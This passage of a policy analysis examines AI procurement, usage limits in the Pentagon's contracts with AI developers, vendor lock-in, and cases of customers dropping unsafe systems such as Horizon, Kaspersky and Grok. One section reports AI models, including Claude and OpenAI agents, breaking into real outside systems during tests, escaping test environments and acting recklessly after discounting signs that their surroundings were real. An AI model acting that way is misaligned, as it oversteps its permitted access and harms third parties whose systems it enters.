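The parts of its agreement that OpenAI has published allow any lawful use and address surveillance and autonomous weapons by referring to existing laws and Pentagon policies. Tillipman (2026) argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that this leaves the government to interpret the limits, whereas Anthropic wanted prohibitions that it could enforce itself. OpenAI says the agreement refers to those laws and policies as they stood at signing, which would protect it against later changes to the rules but not against new interpretations of the existing ones.

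After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two additions on 2 March. One provides that the Pentagon will not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman warns that the word could allow a great deal. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map a foreign group's contacts and it returns a list that includes Americans. The Pentagon would then have that information even though the analyst did not set out to monitor them.

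The other addition bars the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, from using OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This is probably OpenAI's firmest limit, because a user's identity is much easier to check than their intent, and OpenAI says it controls access to the system.

If the Pentagon broke the terms, OpenAI would have few quick remedies. Under ordinary procurement rules, a contractor usually has to keep working during a dispute and seek money afterwards. The Pentagon also buys AI through more flexible contracts called other transactions, which give a supplier only the remedies it negotiated. OpenAI hasn't said which kind it signed. It could terminate the agreement, but only after the forbidden use had taken place, and the government might not let it leave. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used its legal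 powers to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

OpenAI's technical safeguards could work faster. The company runs its own filters and keeps security-cleared staff involved, so it could block a request before the model answers. But a filter might block something the law allows, and the published terms do not settle whether the filter or the all-lawful-uses term would then prevail. Hegseth's memorandum is some evidence that the term would, since in it he told officials to choose models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Altman told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to accept them "even if our safety stack annoys them". He was counting on the government needing the models enough to tolerate the safeguards, and Anthropic may have done the same.

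Google and xAI have said less about their terms. Hegseth's instruction also covers their contracts, so they have presumably accepted the same language, but it is unclear which technical safeguards either company keeps on classified networks. Altman predicted that at least one competitor, probably xAI, would in effect offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted, but he had a reason to make OpenAI's safeguards look strong by comparison.

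None of the three companies is publicly known to have refused any Pentagon use of its models. This is weak evidence that they never will. ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil only on 31 August, and outsiders would probably not hear about a blocked request on a classified network. A company that has accepted all lawful uses also has fewer occasions to refuse.

### Visibility, technical control and dependence

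| Supplier and customer | Customer's dependence | What the supplier could see | Could it cut the service? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Unit 8200 | Moderate; other clouds available | Its own business records | Yes, service by service | Unit reportedly moved its data to Amazon |
| SpaceX, Ukraine | Very high; no equal substitute | Probably location and speed | Yes, by area or speed | Ukraine stayed and courted Musk |
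| Google, Pentagon (2018) | Low | The project's general purpose | It let the contract end | Pentagon used other contractors |
| OpenAI, Pentagon (2026) | Growing; several rivals approved | Requests that pass through its filters | Technically, yes | No publicly known refusal |

Microsoft and SpaceX could enforce limits on governments that were already using their services because they controlled the equipment. But Microsoft couldn't use that control until it learned from journalists what the unit was storing. An AI developer that runs its own service but promises not to read a government's requests would be in much the same position.

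Dependence seems to have affected the customer's response more than the supplier's ability to act. Unit 8200 moved to another supplier, while Ukraine had no alternative and has had to accept limits it strongly dislikes. Ukraine's position resembles that of the agency in the worked example, which accepts a developer's limits because the developer can cut supply at once. The theory also predicted that suppliers would seldom cut off a system on which lives depend. SpaceX has never shut down Ukraine's entire service, but it has been willing to impose smaller restrictions. A supplier that can disable one function at a time may therefore keep its leverage even when it would not shut down the whole service.

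It may matter just as much that Microsoft and SpaceX are American companies and each restricted a foreign government. Israel could take its business elsewhere and Ukraine could complain, but neither could tell every US agency and defence contractor to drop the supplier, as the Trump administration tried to do to Anthropic. SpaceX was more cautious with the US government, which has about $22 billion in contracts with it. During a quarrel in 2025, after President Trump threatened to end contracts with Musk's companies, Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts, then withdrew the threat.

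Four cases are too few to separate these influences, and they are not a random sample. The public learns of a limit when a company announces it, an employee leaks it or a customer protests. It rarely learns that a supplier quietly turned down a use before signing, or that a government broke a limit without anyone noticing. Unit 8200's use of Azure nearly went unnoticed. The cases show that a supplier can enforce limits on a government that depends on it heavily, but not how often suppliers try or succeed. The most informative test would be for OpenAI's filters to block something the Pentagon considered lawful and important, because OpenAI would then have both visibility and control against a government with the power to punish it.

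## Have customers dropped systems that were found unsafe?

Customers sometimes drop a system they consider unsafe, but it can take years, and some never try. Most US agencies with Kaspersky's anti-virus software removed it within about three months of a government order in 2017. The UK's Post Office still uses Horizon, an accounting system that a court found unreliable in 2019. The Pentagon signed a contract with xAI days after xAI's Grok model posted antisemitic remarks. No customer has publicly dropped a model since AI systems from several developers broke into real companies' computers during tests in 2026.

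These cases are a better guide than the removal of Claude to what happens when a model proves unsafe, because no newly discovered fault led to Claude's removal.

| System | When the problem became known | When use ended | What stood in the way | Who could decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | To Fujitsu staff by 2006; established in court in December 2019 | Still in use | No ready replacement; old, complex software; money | Post Office board, with government funding |
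| Kaspersky software | Official suspicions public by mid-2017; no proven breach | Branded products mostly gone by December 2017; embedded code remained in 2019 | Code hidden inside other companies' products | Department of Homeland Security, then Congress |
| Grok | July 2025 | Not dropped; use expanded | Little or no switching cost | Pentagon, General Services Administration, White House |
| Models in the 2026 break-ins | Mostly July to September 2026 | No customer publicly stopped | Rival models had similar incidents | Each customer |

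### Horizon

Post Office branches use Horizon to record sales and work out how much cash they should hold. Fujitsu has supplied it under a contract signed in July 1999. Subpostmasters, who run most branches as small businesses, generally had to cover any shortfall that Horizon showed. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of them for theft or false accounting.

On 16 December 2019, the High Court found in *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd (No 6)* that Horizon could have caused shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so many times. It found that the version used from 2000 to 2010 was "not remotely robust", and that the online version that followed was slightly better but did not deserve the confidence the Post Office had expressed in it. The Post Office's own expert accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs causing lasting errors in branch accounts.

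Some people had known about the faults for much longer. In February 2006, a Fujitsu employee wrote that one problem had "been around for years" and affected several sites most weeks. In July 2016, the Post Office's board approved a strategy that described its computer systems as unfit for purpose, expensive and difficult to change. That month its chief executive, Paula Vennells, asked for a report on a blogger's criticisms of Horizon, including a £24,000 error. A senior manager set up an urgent review but called it off the same day. The emails the court saw were too heavily redacted to show why.

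The Post Office had a reason not to examine Horizon too closely. It had relied on the system's figures to accuse people of crimes, and admitting they were unreliable would invite claims for compensation. By January 2026 the government had set aside £1.8 billion for redress and paid out £1.4 billion of it, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2026). This cost is separate from the cost of switching. A customer that has made serious decisions based on a faulty system may keep defending it even if a replacement is available.

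When Horizon wrongly reported that money was missing, the subpostmaster usually bore the loss, not the Post Office. Horizon therefore also illustrates the worked example's prediction that a customer would be slower to leave if it gave too little weight to harm suffered by other people.

The Post Office had a reasonable argument for keeping Horizon running after the judgment. Fujitsu had moved it to a new version in 2017, and the experts on both sides agreed that this version was far more robust. The judge also warned against automatically applying his findings to the system as it stood in December 2019. A sudden shutdown would have disrupted banking, mail and government services at about 11,500 branches. In effect, the Post Office had reduced the harm without dropping Horizon by having Fujitsu repair it. But the experts attributed part of the improvement to the discovery of bugs in live use,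 so subpostmasters had in effect been testing the system.

### Seven years of trying to replace it

The Post Office has repeatedly extended Fujitsu's contract since the judgment. An extension agreed in 2021 was to run to March 2024, with an option for one more year. The Post Office also obtained help to eventually leave Fujitsu, including access to some of Fujitsu's intellectual property and cooperation in handing the work to a new supplier.

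In May 2022 the Post Office announced that it would build its own replacement for Horizon, called New Branch IT, by 2025. Computing's *Post Office IT’s rush for discount led to mistakes and delays* reports that the Post Office bought the new counter equipment in late 2023 despite concerns that it might not fit existing branches, and that thousands of units ended up in a warehouse. Government reviewers rated the project "currently unachievable". Its budget had grown from £180 million to £1.1 billion, and it was as much as five years late, according to Computer Weekly's *Can the Post Office project to replace Horizon be rescued*.

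The Post Office gave up on this plan in 2025, as TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system* reported, and looked for outside suppliers instead. Meanwhile it extended Fujitsu's contract to March 2026 and then to March 2027. The last extension is worth £41 million, and the Post Office may need another six to twelve months, according to its *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025). Fujitsu will therefore have supplied Horizon for at least seven years and three months after the judgment, and possibly for more than eight.

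The same notice explains why the Post Office could not simply change contractor. Horizon combines five systems (financial services, banking, government services, mail and retail) and uses outdated versions of programming languages. Its parts are so interdependent that changing any of them is difficult. Similar products exist, but none met all the Post Office's needs without a lot of extra development. A hurried change might interrupt service, cause problems with moving the data and lose the knowledge of people who understood the system.

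The Post Office had a legal reason to emphasise these difficulties, because the rule it used allows an extension without competition only if changing contractor is impractical. But its own failed project suggests they were real. It spent years and a great deal of money trying to leave Fujitsu, and still depended on the company at the end.

Authority to replace Horizon was also divided. The Post Office's board could choose a new system, but the government owns the company and had to provide much of the money. The Stack quotes the Post Office as saying that it expected this funding, though the money was "not contractually committed". The subpostmasters' case was about what Horizon had done to them, and neither they nor the court could order the Post Office to stop using it.

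Fujitsu says it also wanted to leave. Paul Patterson, a director of its European services business, told MPs in January 2026 that Horizon was an "end-of-life product" that still had bugs, and that Fujitsu had extended the contract only because the government and the Post Office asked it to. He offered to walk away from the company's government contracts if MPs wished, but thought this would harm the public. He had reason to sound reluctant to stay, since the chair of the Business and Trade Committee had just suggested that Fujitsu was behaving like a parasite on the British state. Still, if he was sincere, his account fits the theory that a supplier finds it hard to cut off a service that many outsiders depend on.

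The Post Office finally chose new suppliers in May 2026. According to its *Horizon Replacement Programme* announcement, the consulting firm Accenture will learn from Fujitsu how to run Horizon, and will build the new systems with OneView Commerce, a retail software company. OneView Commerce (2026) announced its contract on 24 August. A third company, Escher, will supply software for setting up individual transactions. In *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*, the Post Office said it was still working out the timetable and would introduce the new system in phases.

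A customer can leave a supplier it no longer trusts and still be using that supplier's software years later. Accenture is to take over the existing Horizon system from Fujitsu and keep it running until branches have a replacement. The tender for this work, the Post Office's *Horizon Replacement Services* (2025), proposed an initial five-year term, to June 2031, with two optional extra years. It also listed continued reliance on Fujitsu as a risk if the handover ran late.

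### Kaspersky

In 2017, several US agencies were using anti-virus software from Kaspersky Lab, a Russian company. Officials worried that Russian law could force the company to help Russian spies. The worry was serious because anti-virus software can read any file on a computer, send files to its maker and carry out instructions from outside. Kaspersky denied improper ties to the Russian government. The US government was responding to a suspected danger, since a Homeland Security official said in November 2017 that the department had no conclusive evidence that the software had led to a breach of any federal network (Fortune, 2017).

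The US government's response to concerns about Kaspersky software was uneven at first. Defense One's *The US Government Is Still Installing Russian Software on Its PCs* (2017) reported in June that agencies were still buying the software despite alarm among intelligence officials. In July the General Services Administration removed Kaspersky from government-wide contracts, which made new purchases harder but left existing copies in place.

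On 13 September, the acting secretary of homeland security, Elaine Duke, issued a binding directive to civilian agencies. DHS's *BOD 17-01* set three steps, each counted from that date:

- Within 30 days, agencies had to search their systems and report any Kaspersky products they found, along with the number of computers affected.
- Within 60 days, they had to submit a plan for removing the products, including the likely cost, any security functions they would lose and any replacement they had chosen.
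- At 90 days, they had to start carrying out the plan, then report every 30 days until they had finished.

The directive's third step required agencies to start removing the software by day 90, not to finish by then. The department chose to phase out the software rather than shut it down immediately, even though it suspected the software of exposing government files to a foreign power. It also gave Kaspersky a chance to respond before the 90 days were up.

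Agencies moved faster than the directive required. Nextgov's *DHS finds Kaspersky software at 15 percent of agencies* (2017) reported that 96 of 102 agencies had completed the search by mid-November, and about 15% had found Kaspersky products. The other six were very small agencies that needed help. At the end of November, Nextgov's *Government Has Completed Phase Two of Kaspersky Ban* (2017) reported that every agency had searched its networks and that those with the software had plans to replace it. On 13 December, the day after the 90 days ended, a Homeland Security official said the government was "for the most part" done removing Kaspersky-branded products. Kaspersky Lab quoted the remark in its lawsuit as evidence that agencies had not waited for the process to finish.

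In May 2018, Nextgov's *Kaspersky is Off All Federal Networks but Remains on Contractor Systems* reported that the software was gone from all federal systems. Two weeks later, The Daily Beast's *U.S. Government Can’t Get Controversial Kaspersky Lab Software Off Its Networks* reported nearly the opposite. The articles described different things. The directive covered products sold under Kaspersky's name and expressly excluded Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. A wider ban, which Congress had passed in December 2017, covered any hardware, software or service that Kaspersky had supplied even in part, and gave agencies until 1 October 2018 to comply.

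The wider ban was much harder to carry out. Other companies had built Kaspersky's code into firewalls, routers and other equipment, and officials had no complete list of them. Some contractors did not know their products contained it. Agencies might have to replace an affected device entirely, and Congress had provided no money for this. One official told The Daily Beast that it would take "way longer than a year".

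That forecast seems to have been right. In September 2018, a lawyer who advised contractors expected many of them to be running Kaspersky software after the deadline, partly because some did not realise the ban applied to them (Nextgov's *As Kaspersky Deadline Approaches, Fears Loom That Contractors Aren’t Prepared* (2018)). About a year later, security researchers who had studied traffic to Kaspersky's servers told Forbes that its software was still on sensitive government systems, probably inside other companies' products.

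### Why the branded software left so quickly

An agency that dropped Kaspersky could buy another anti-virus program that did much the same job. Staff did not have to learn a new way of working, because anti-virus software mostly runs in the background. Few agencies had been using Kaspersky. A single department also had the legal power to order all civilian agencies to act, so the agencies did not each have to decide what to do.

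Removing the anti-virus software still took some work. Other programs exchange information with such software, and FCW's *DHS* (2017) quoted a former official who said that traces of a program often remain after someone uninstalls it. An agency with strict security rules also had to keep its computers protected during the change.

Comparing Kaspersky's branded software with its embedded code gives better evidence about integration than comparing Kaspersky with Horizon. Horizon differs from an anti-virus program in almost every respect, including its size, its age and the country that used it. The branded software and the embedded code came from the same company and were suspected of posing a similar danger, and the same government had to remove both. Most of the branded software was gone in three months, while some of the embedded code apparently remained after two years.

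Depth of integration may not explain all of that difference. The embedded code was also harder to find, although the Pentagon's contractors had similar trouble finding Claude. Officials may also have thought the embedded code less dangerous. Juniper Networks, for example, said Kaspersky's software had been switched off by default in its older products.

Kaspersky failed to stop the removal in court. In 2018, a federal appeals court rejected its argument that Congress had punished it without a trial (Justia, *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, 2018). Unlike the litigation over Claude, Kaspersky's did not make agencies hesitate, perhaps because few officials expected the company to return or wanted it back.

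### Grok

Dependence does not easily explain the US government's treatment of Grok, because the government hardly used the model when its faults became public. On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on the social network X praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised four days later and blamed an update to the software around the model. The company said the update had been live for about 16 hours and had made Grok echo extremist posts by users.

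On 14 July, six days after the posts, the Pentagon announced an agreement with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside one with Anthropic. Officials had presumably settled most of the terms before the incident, but they could have postponed the announcement with little disruption, since no military system relied on Grok.

Wired reported in August 2025 that the General Services Administration had been preparing to offer Grok to civilian agencies, but dropped xAI from its plans after Grok's antisemitic posts. Later that month, Wired reported that the White House had told the agency to put Grok back on its list of approved products as soon as possible. In September, the agency announced that it would offer Grok for 42 cents. If Wired's account is right, the officials in charge of buying AI dropped a model they considered unsuitable, and people with more authority overruled them.

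The US government continued to adopt Grok after further incidents. Around the start of 2026, X users had Grok turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it. On 12 January, while regulators in several countries were still looking into the images, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Grok would operate on the Pentagon's networks. It joined GenAI.mil on 31 August.

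The Pentagon could defend this as a reasonable judgement of the risk. If xAI's explanation was correct, the antisemitic posts came from the public version's instructions, and a government version could use different ones. A tool for summarising logistics reports does not need to edit photographs. An official might also think the military should care less about a model's offensive remarks than about whether it refuses lawful orders, and Hegseth had made that a priority for every supplier.

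This defence is more convincing about the particular outputs than about the company that produced them. If an update can make a model praise Hitler within hours, that suggests the developer did not test the update properly before releasing it. A government customer relies on the same company to test the government's version. The Pentagon can run tests too, but it would have to know what to look for.

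The Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic may have played some part later. By January 2026 the two were in a dispute, and any rival, even one with a poor safety record, would have given the Pentagon a better fallback. This is only an inference, and it can't explain the July 2025 agreement, which came before the dispute. The government's political relationship with Elon Musk, who runs xAI, may also have mattered. Either way, the government began relying on Grok after it had seen the faults, so the difficulty of switching away doesn't explain its choice.

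### The break-ins of 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide their actions.

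Other developers had similar incidents. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, and OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and hacked other systems.

No customer has publicly suspended or dropped any of these models as a result. The Pentagon was removing Claude at the time, but for reasons dating from February. It added ChatGPT to GenAI.mil on 31 August, a month after Anthropic's first disclosure. The most visible official response has come from the European Commission. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI.

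Some customers may have reacted even though none is publicly known to have left. A bank or a ministry could have disconnected an agent from the internet, delayed a new project or moved some work elsewhere without announcing it. Companies often keep their security arrangements confidential. A customer that wanted to leave might still be preparing, since only a few months have passed and deeply integrated systems take longer than that to replace.

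Customers also had some good reasons to stay. The models were attacking computers because testers had asked them to, and most customers never ask for this. A customer whose model drafts letters and has no access to other systems would face little danger from the same fault. The incidents are more worrying for a customer whose agents can run programs and reach the internet, because a model that ignores signs that it is doing real damage might also ignore them in other work.

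A government can act quickly on a reported weakness in an AI model, as the US Commerce Department did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. But the department acted as a regulator, not a customer, so it did not have to find another way to do the work that people had been using the models for.

### Learning about faults from the supplier

A customer can only leave an unsafe system if it knows the system is unsafe, and the supplier often knows first. The Post Office relied on Fujitsu to work out whether a bug had caused a shortfall. Only Fujitsu could retrieve the full record of which buttons someone had pressed in a branch, and it had a system of charges for doing so. Its engineers kept thousands of reports on known errors, and in some of them staff debated whether to tell the Post Office or the subpostmasters about a problem.

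Fujitsu did not correct its wrong evidence about remote access until shortly before the trial. Richard Roll, a former employee, said that staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Fujitsu's witnesses first told the court that this was impossible, then conceded that he was right. The Post Office's expert had accepted Fujitsu's original account and did not properly correct his opinion afterwards. According to the *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*, a Post Office briefing on the ruling, staff probably used such powers about once a day over the system's lifetime. Nobody could be sure, because there were no logs of this access before 2009, and from then until 2015 the logs recorded only when someone logged on or off.

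Even a court struggled to get the full record. Fujitsu produced about 5,000 more error reports in September 2019, months after the trial ended and too late for the judge to consider them. A customer without a lawsuit or the power to demand documents would have learned much less.

AI customers are in a similar position regarding the break-ins. The incidents happened during tests, so no customer could have noticed them in its own use of the models. Anthropic chose to publish what it found, and its customers had to rely largely on its account of the cause. xAI likewise gave the only detailed explanation of why Grok had posted antisemitic remarks, though anyone on X could see the remarks.

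Some information comes from elsewhere. UK government testers reported a separate incident involving one of Anthropic's models. Companies may also notice and complain if a model enters their systems. But outside testers see only the versions and situations they test, and a victim may not know which model was responsible.

A customer that reacts strongly to every disclosure can make this problem worse. Suppose two developers have the same number of dangerous incidents, but only one publishes them. A customer that leaves that developer for the other becomes no safer and teaches both to disclose less. If customers never react, however, a developer loses no business by releasing models with serious faults. A customer can avoid part of this dilemma by judging how serious a fault is and how well the developer has dealt with it, but this again requires information that the developer controls.

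The customer's attitude also matters. Fujitsu withheld information from the Post Office, but the Post Office also called off an inquiry that its chief executive had requested. Better disclosure would have helped only if someone at the Post Office had been willing to act on it.

### When the alternative has the same fault

Replacing a system makes a customer safer only if the new one is less dangerous. With Kaspersky, officials were worried about a program subject to Russian law. Rival anti-virus programs also had nearly complete access to a computer, but those from American companies were not subject to Russian law, so agencies could remove that risk by switching to one of them.

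A customer that left Anthropic over the 2026 break-ins for OpenAI, Google or Meta would have moved to another developer whose models had entered real systems during tests. The models may not have been equally dangerous, because the tests differed and some developers may have looked harder for incidents than others. This uncertainty gives a customer a reason to stay, because it would pay the full cost of switching without knowing whether the new model was safer.

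In the worked example, a deeply integrated agency would switch to a safe rival once its present model caused more than 0.83 a month in expected harm. But if the present model causes 2 a month and the rival causes 1.5, switching would reduce expected harm by only 0.5 a month, so the agency stays. It stays even though it knows that its model causes more than twice the expected harm at which it would switch to a safe one.

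Models from different developers may share faults because the developers train them in similar ways, on much of the same text, and reward them for completing tasks. If so, having several approved suppliers would protect a customer better against one company's outage or refusal than against a weakness all the models share. For example, the Pentagon's agreements with eight companies did not necessarily give it a model that would behave more cautiously when a test environment turned out to be real.

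When Accenture takes over Horizon from Fujitsu, it will run the same software, with whatever bugs remain. The change may still help, because Accenture has no past conduct to defend and may be more open about errors. But subpostmasters will keep using Horizon until the new system reaches their branches, and the Post Office has not yet published a date for that.

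## What would keep leaving possible, and for whom?

A customer can do much of the work of leaving an AI developer before it has a reason to leave. It can approve a second supplier, negotiate exit terms, keep its own tests and practise switching. All of these steps would help the customer drop a model that turned out to be unsafe, and most would also make it easier to drop a developer that insists on usage limits.

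How much the customer's ability to switch suppliers matters to the developer depends on what the developer wants its limits to achieve. If it only wants to keep its own model out of mass surveillance, it can refuse and let the customer go elsewhere. If it wants to prevent the surveillance, refusing works only when the customer can't get a suitable model from another supplier.

### Why a supplier may want a rival

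*Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) shows that a company with no competitors can sometimes earn more by helping to create one. Customers who must spend heavily to set up a new product know that its only supplier can raise the price afterwards, so they may never buy it. The supplier can reassure them by committing in advance to let a competitor in after they have set up. This raises its profits only if the set-up costs are large. If they are small, it can usually earn as much without any commitment on price.

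Suppose an AI model is worth 10 a year to an agency for two years and costs its developer nothing to supply. The developer can't pay customers to sign up, because some would take the money and never use the model.

- If setting up costs 3, the developer can charge 7 in the first year and 10 in the second. It earns 17, which is all the deal is worth.
- If setting up costs 12, the agency expects to pay the full 10 in the second year, so even a free first year would leave it 2 short. It doesn't sign, and the developer earns nothing.
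- If setting up costs 12 but a rival will be able to serve the agency for 4 in the second year, the developer can't charge more than 4 that year. The agency will then pay up to 4 in the first year as well, and the developer earns about 8.

Developers were already charging federal agencies a dollar or less in 2025, so they had little room to win over hesitant customers by cutting the starting price.

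The arrangement works only if the rival can use what the customer has already set up. Two cloud providers that both offer Claude come close to this, but they supply the same model, with the same faults and normally the same usage limits. Having both protects a customer from an outage at one cloud but not from Anthropic's decisions. Another developer's model would protect the customer from those decisions, but the customer would have to adapt its prompts and agents first.

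Farrell and Gallini's argument is about prices, but a customer may also fear that a developer will tighten its limits once leaving is hard. A developer that made leaving easy from the start might therefore win customers who would otherwise avoid integrating its model deeply. But it would give up most of the leverage that deep integration might have given it.

### The Pentagon's several models

The Pentagon now wants several models. In September 2026, Emil Michael told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute" with Anthropic, Vincent reported. He said the leading developer changes from month to month, and the department might have been tied to one that had fallen behind.

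The Pentagon can have several models and still lack a second source for some tasks. Michael said Maven's users valued ChatGPT and Grok for different qualities, depending on the mission. If one unit builds its work around ChatGPT and another around Grok, each still depends on a single developer. The department would have a second source only if each unit could do its work on the other model at short notice.

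A ready substitute makes it easier to leave a model because of its faults. It also makes it easier to leave because of the supplier's limits on its use, unless the substitute has the same limits. The Pentagon's substitutes don't have Anthropic's two limits, because the department asks every supplier to accept all lawful uses.

A ready substitute makes it easier for a developer to refuse uses it objects to. The government has less reason to compel supply when it can get a similar model elsewhere, and refusing doesn't deprive soldiers or patients of a model they rely on. But the developer also has less power to stop the government from pursuing that use with another model.

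Punishing a developer for refusing may discourage other companies from becoming alternative suppliers. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) argues that technology companies will reconsider whether government business is worth the risk if an agency can respond to a contract dispute with a security designation. The four associations that filed it represent government contractors, so they have an interest in the outcome. Eight companies had still agreed to do classified work by May, so any such effect has not yet left the Pentagon short of large suppliers, though smaller companies may be easier to deter.

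### The duty to stop in M-25-21

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. One of them, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), requires agencies to stop some uses of AI. It calls a use "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Examples include diagnosing patients and identifying criminal suspects.

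Agencies had a year to apply minimum practices to these uses. They have to test the AI before deploying it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and provide human oversight. People affected by a decision must be able to get a human review where appropriate. If a use doesn't comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality".

The memorandum allows two main exceptions. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer may also waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, review it every year and publish a summary.

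An agency can most easily show such an impediment if it has built critical work around the AI, so the waiver will probably be easiest to justify where a duty to stop would make the most difference. The wording is sensible in one respect, since turning off a hospital's diagnostic system over a missing assessment could harm patients. But it gives an agency no reason to prepare a substitute, and having one would weaken its case for a waiver.

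FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the 3 April 2026 deadline for AI risk management (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

- The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance records for 90 high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage.
- The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. The State Department retired one high-impact use that had been a pilot.
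- The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy decided that some uses were not high-impact after all, which exempted them. Two were Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.
- Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update.

Few agencies used waivers. The Department of Energy had one, which excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review.

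A deadline can therefore get agencies to give up some uses of AI. But FedScoop did not report that anyone had found these uses dangerous, and agencies presumably gave up the ones they needed least. Agencies could also easily keep a use by reclassifying it. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026) reports that in August the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps to evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category. M-25-21 presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision, so whether the advice holds depends on how much weight officials give the AI.

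### Exit terms in M-25-22

The other memorandum, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers buying AI and comes closer to a general policy against lock-in. It warns agencies against "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor". It applies to contracts that agencies put out to tender from about the end of September 2025, and to older contracts when agencies renew them.

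Where applicable, contracts must contain terms that reduce the risk of switching becoming too expensive. Such terms can require the supplier to pass on its knowledge, make data and models portable, grant rights to code written under the contract, and price its products clearly. Agencies should also look for obstacles to leaving when suppliers demonstrate their products, before signing a contract. When an agency decides not to extend a contract, it should agree with the supplier on the format of the agency's data, when access will end, and how to transfer what the agency needs.

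An agency can take less with it when it leaves a frontier model than when it leaves a database. The model's developer can return the agency's documents but is unlikely to hand over the model. If the agency has paid for fine-tuning, the most useful thing it can secure is the right to keep and reuse the training examples.

M-25-22 also encourages agencies to require suppliers to return to an earlier version if a new one performs badly. That requirement would help after an update like the one xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts. It would also let an agency reject a version that the developer had trained to refuse more requests, which weakens the developer's main technical means of influencing a model it no longer controls.

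Both memoranda still appear to be in force. The OECD added the purchasing memorandum to its database of current policies in July (*OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)*, 2026), and the Department of Homeland Security aligned part of its new AI policy with M-25-21 in the autumn. But neither memorandum covers national security systems, so neither applied to Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks. Those systems follow other rules. In June, President Trump told national security agencies to adopt AI faster and work more closely with AI companies, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The agencies with some of the deepest integration therefore have no duty under either memorandum to plan an exit.

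### The General Services Administration's clause

GSA has turned some of these principles into a standard contract clause. In March 2026 it published a first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, for all its AI contracts. As Tillipman pointed out, that draft would have barred AI systems from refusing the government's requests because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". It would have done for civilian agencies roughly what Hegseth's memorandum did for the Pentagon.

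After objections from industry, GSA issued a narrower draft in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the new draft limited how much a supplier would owe towards removing its model. It also required the government to give the supplier written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for breach.

GSA settled on a final text at the end of September. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that it took the form of a "class deviation", a change to GSA's purchasing rules that applies before formal rulemaking. It became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. Four of its terms affect a customer's ability to leave:

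- The government may suspend its use of a model at any time. The June draft allowed this only until the supplier had dealt with the problem.
- A supplier has seven days to report a material change that weakens the model's safeguards, makes its answers more biased or less truthful, or worsens its performance.
- The government may run its own automated tests for safety, bias and truthfulness.
- If the government ends a contract for breach, the supplier owes at most 25% of the value of the affected order towards the cost of removing the model.

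On a $4 million order, the supplier would pay no more than $1 million, even if rebuilding the agency's software cost several times that. An agency that left over a safety concern without proving a breach would presumably pay the whole cost itself.

The right to suspend helps only an agency that can manage without the model. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) highlights a more practical feature of the clause, which combines notice of a model change with access to the successor and tests run by the buyer. An agency told only that its model will disappear in three months still doesn't know whether the new one can do its work.

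The clause leaves less room for a developer's own limits on use, though more than the March draft did. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the clause overrides any conflicting policy or terms of service. A developer's usage policy therefore can't take away a right that the clause gives the government. Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) doesn't mention the March draft's ban on refusals in its account of the final text, but says that developers must make reasonable efforts to have their models prioritize accuracy and objectivity. In the same article, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called the final version a significant improvement but thought an official could still use this wording to "force the hand of a vendor".

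### Notice of faults and time to leave

The duty to report changes may not cover the most important kind of safety news, the discovery of a serious fault in a model that hasn't changed. When Claude models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, their developer learned something new about them, but the models need not have changed. A supplier could reasonably read GSA's seven-day rule as not applying to such a discovery. A stronger term would require developers to report any serious fault they find in a customer's model or a closely related one, even if the fault appears only in testing.

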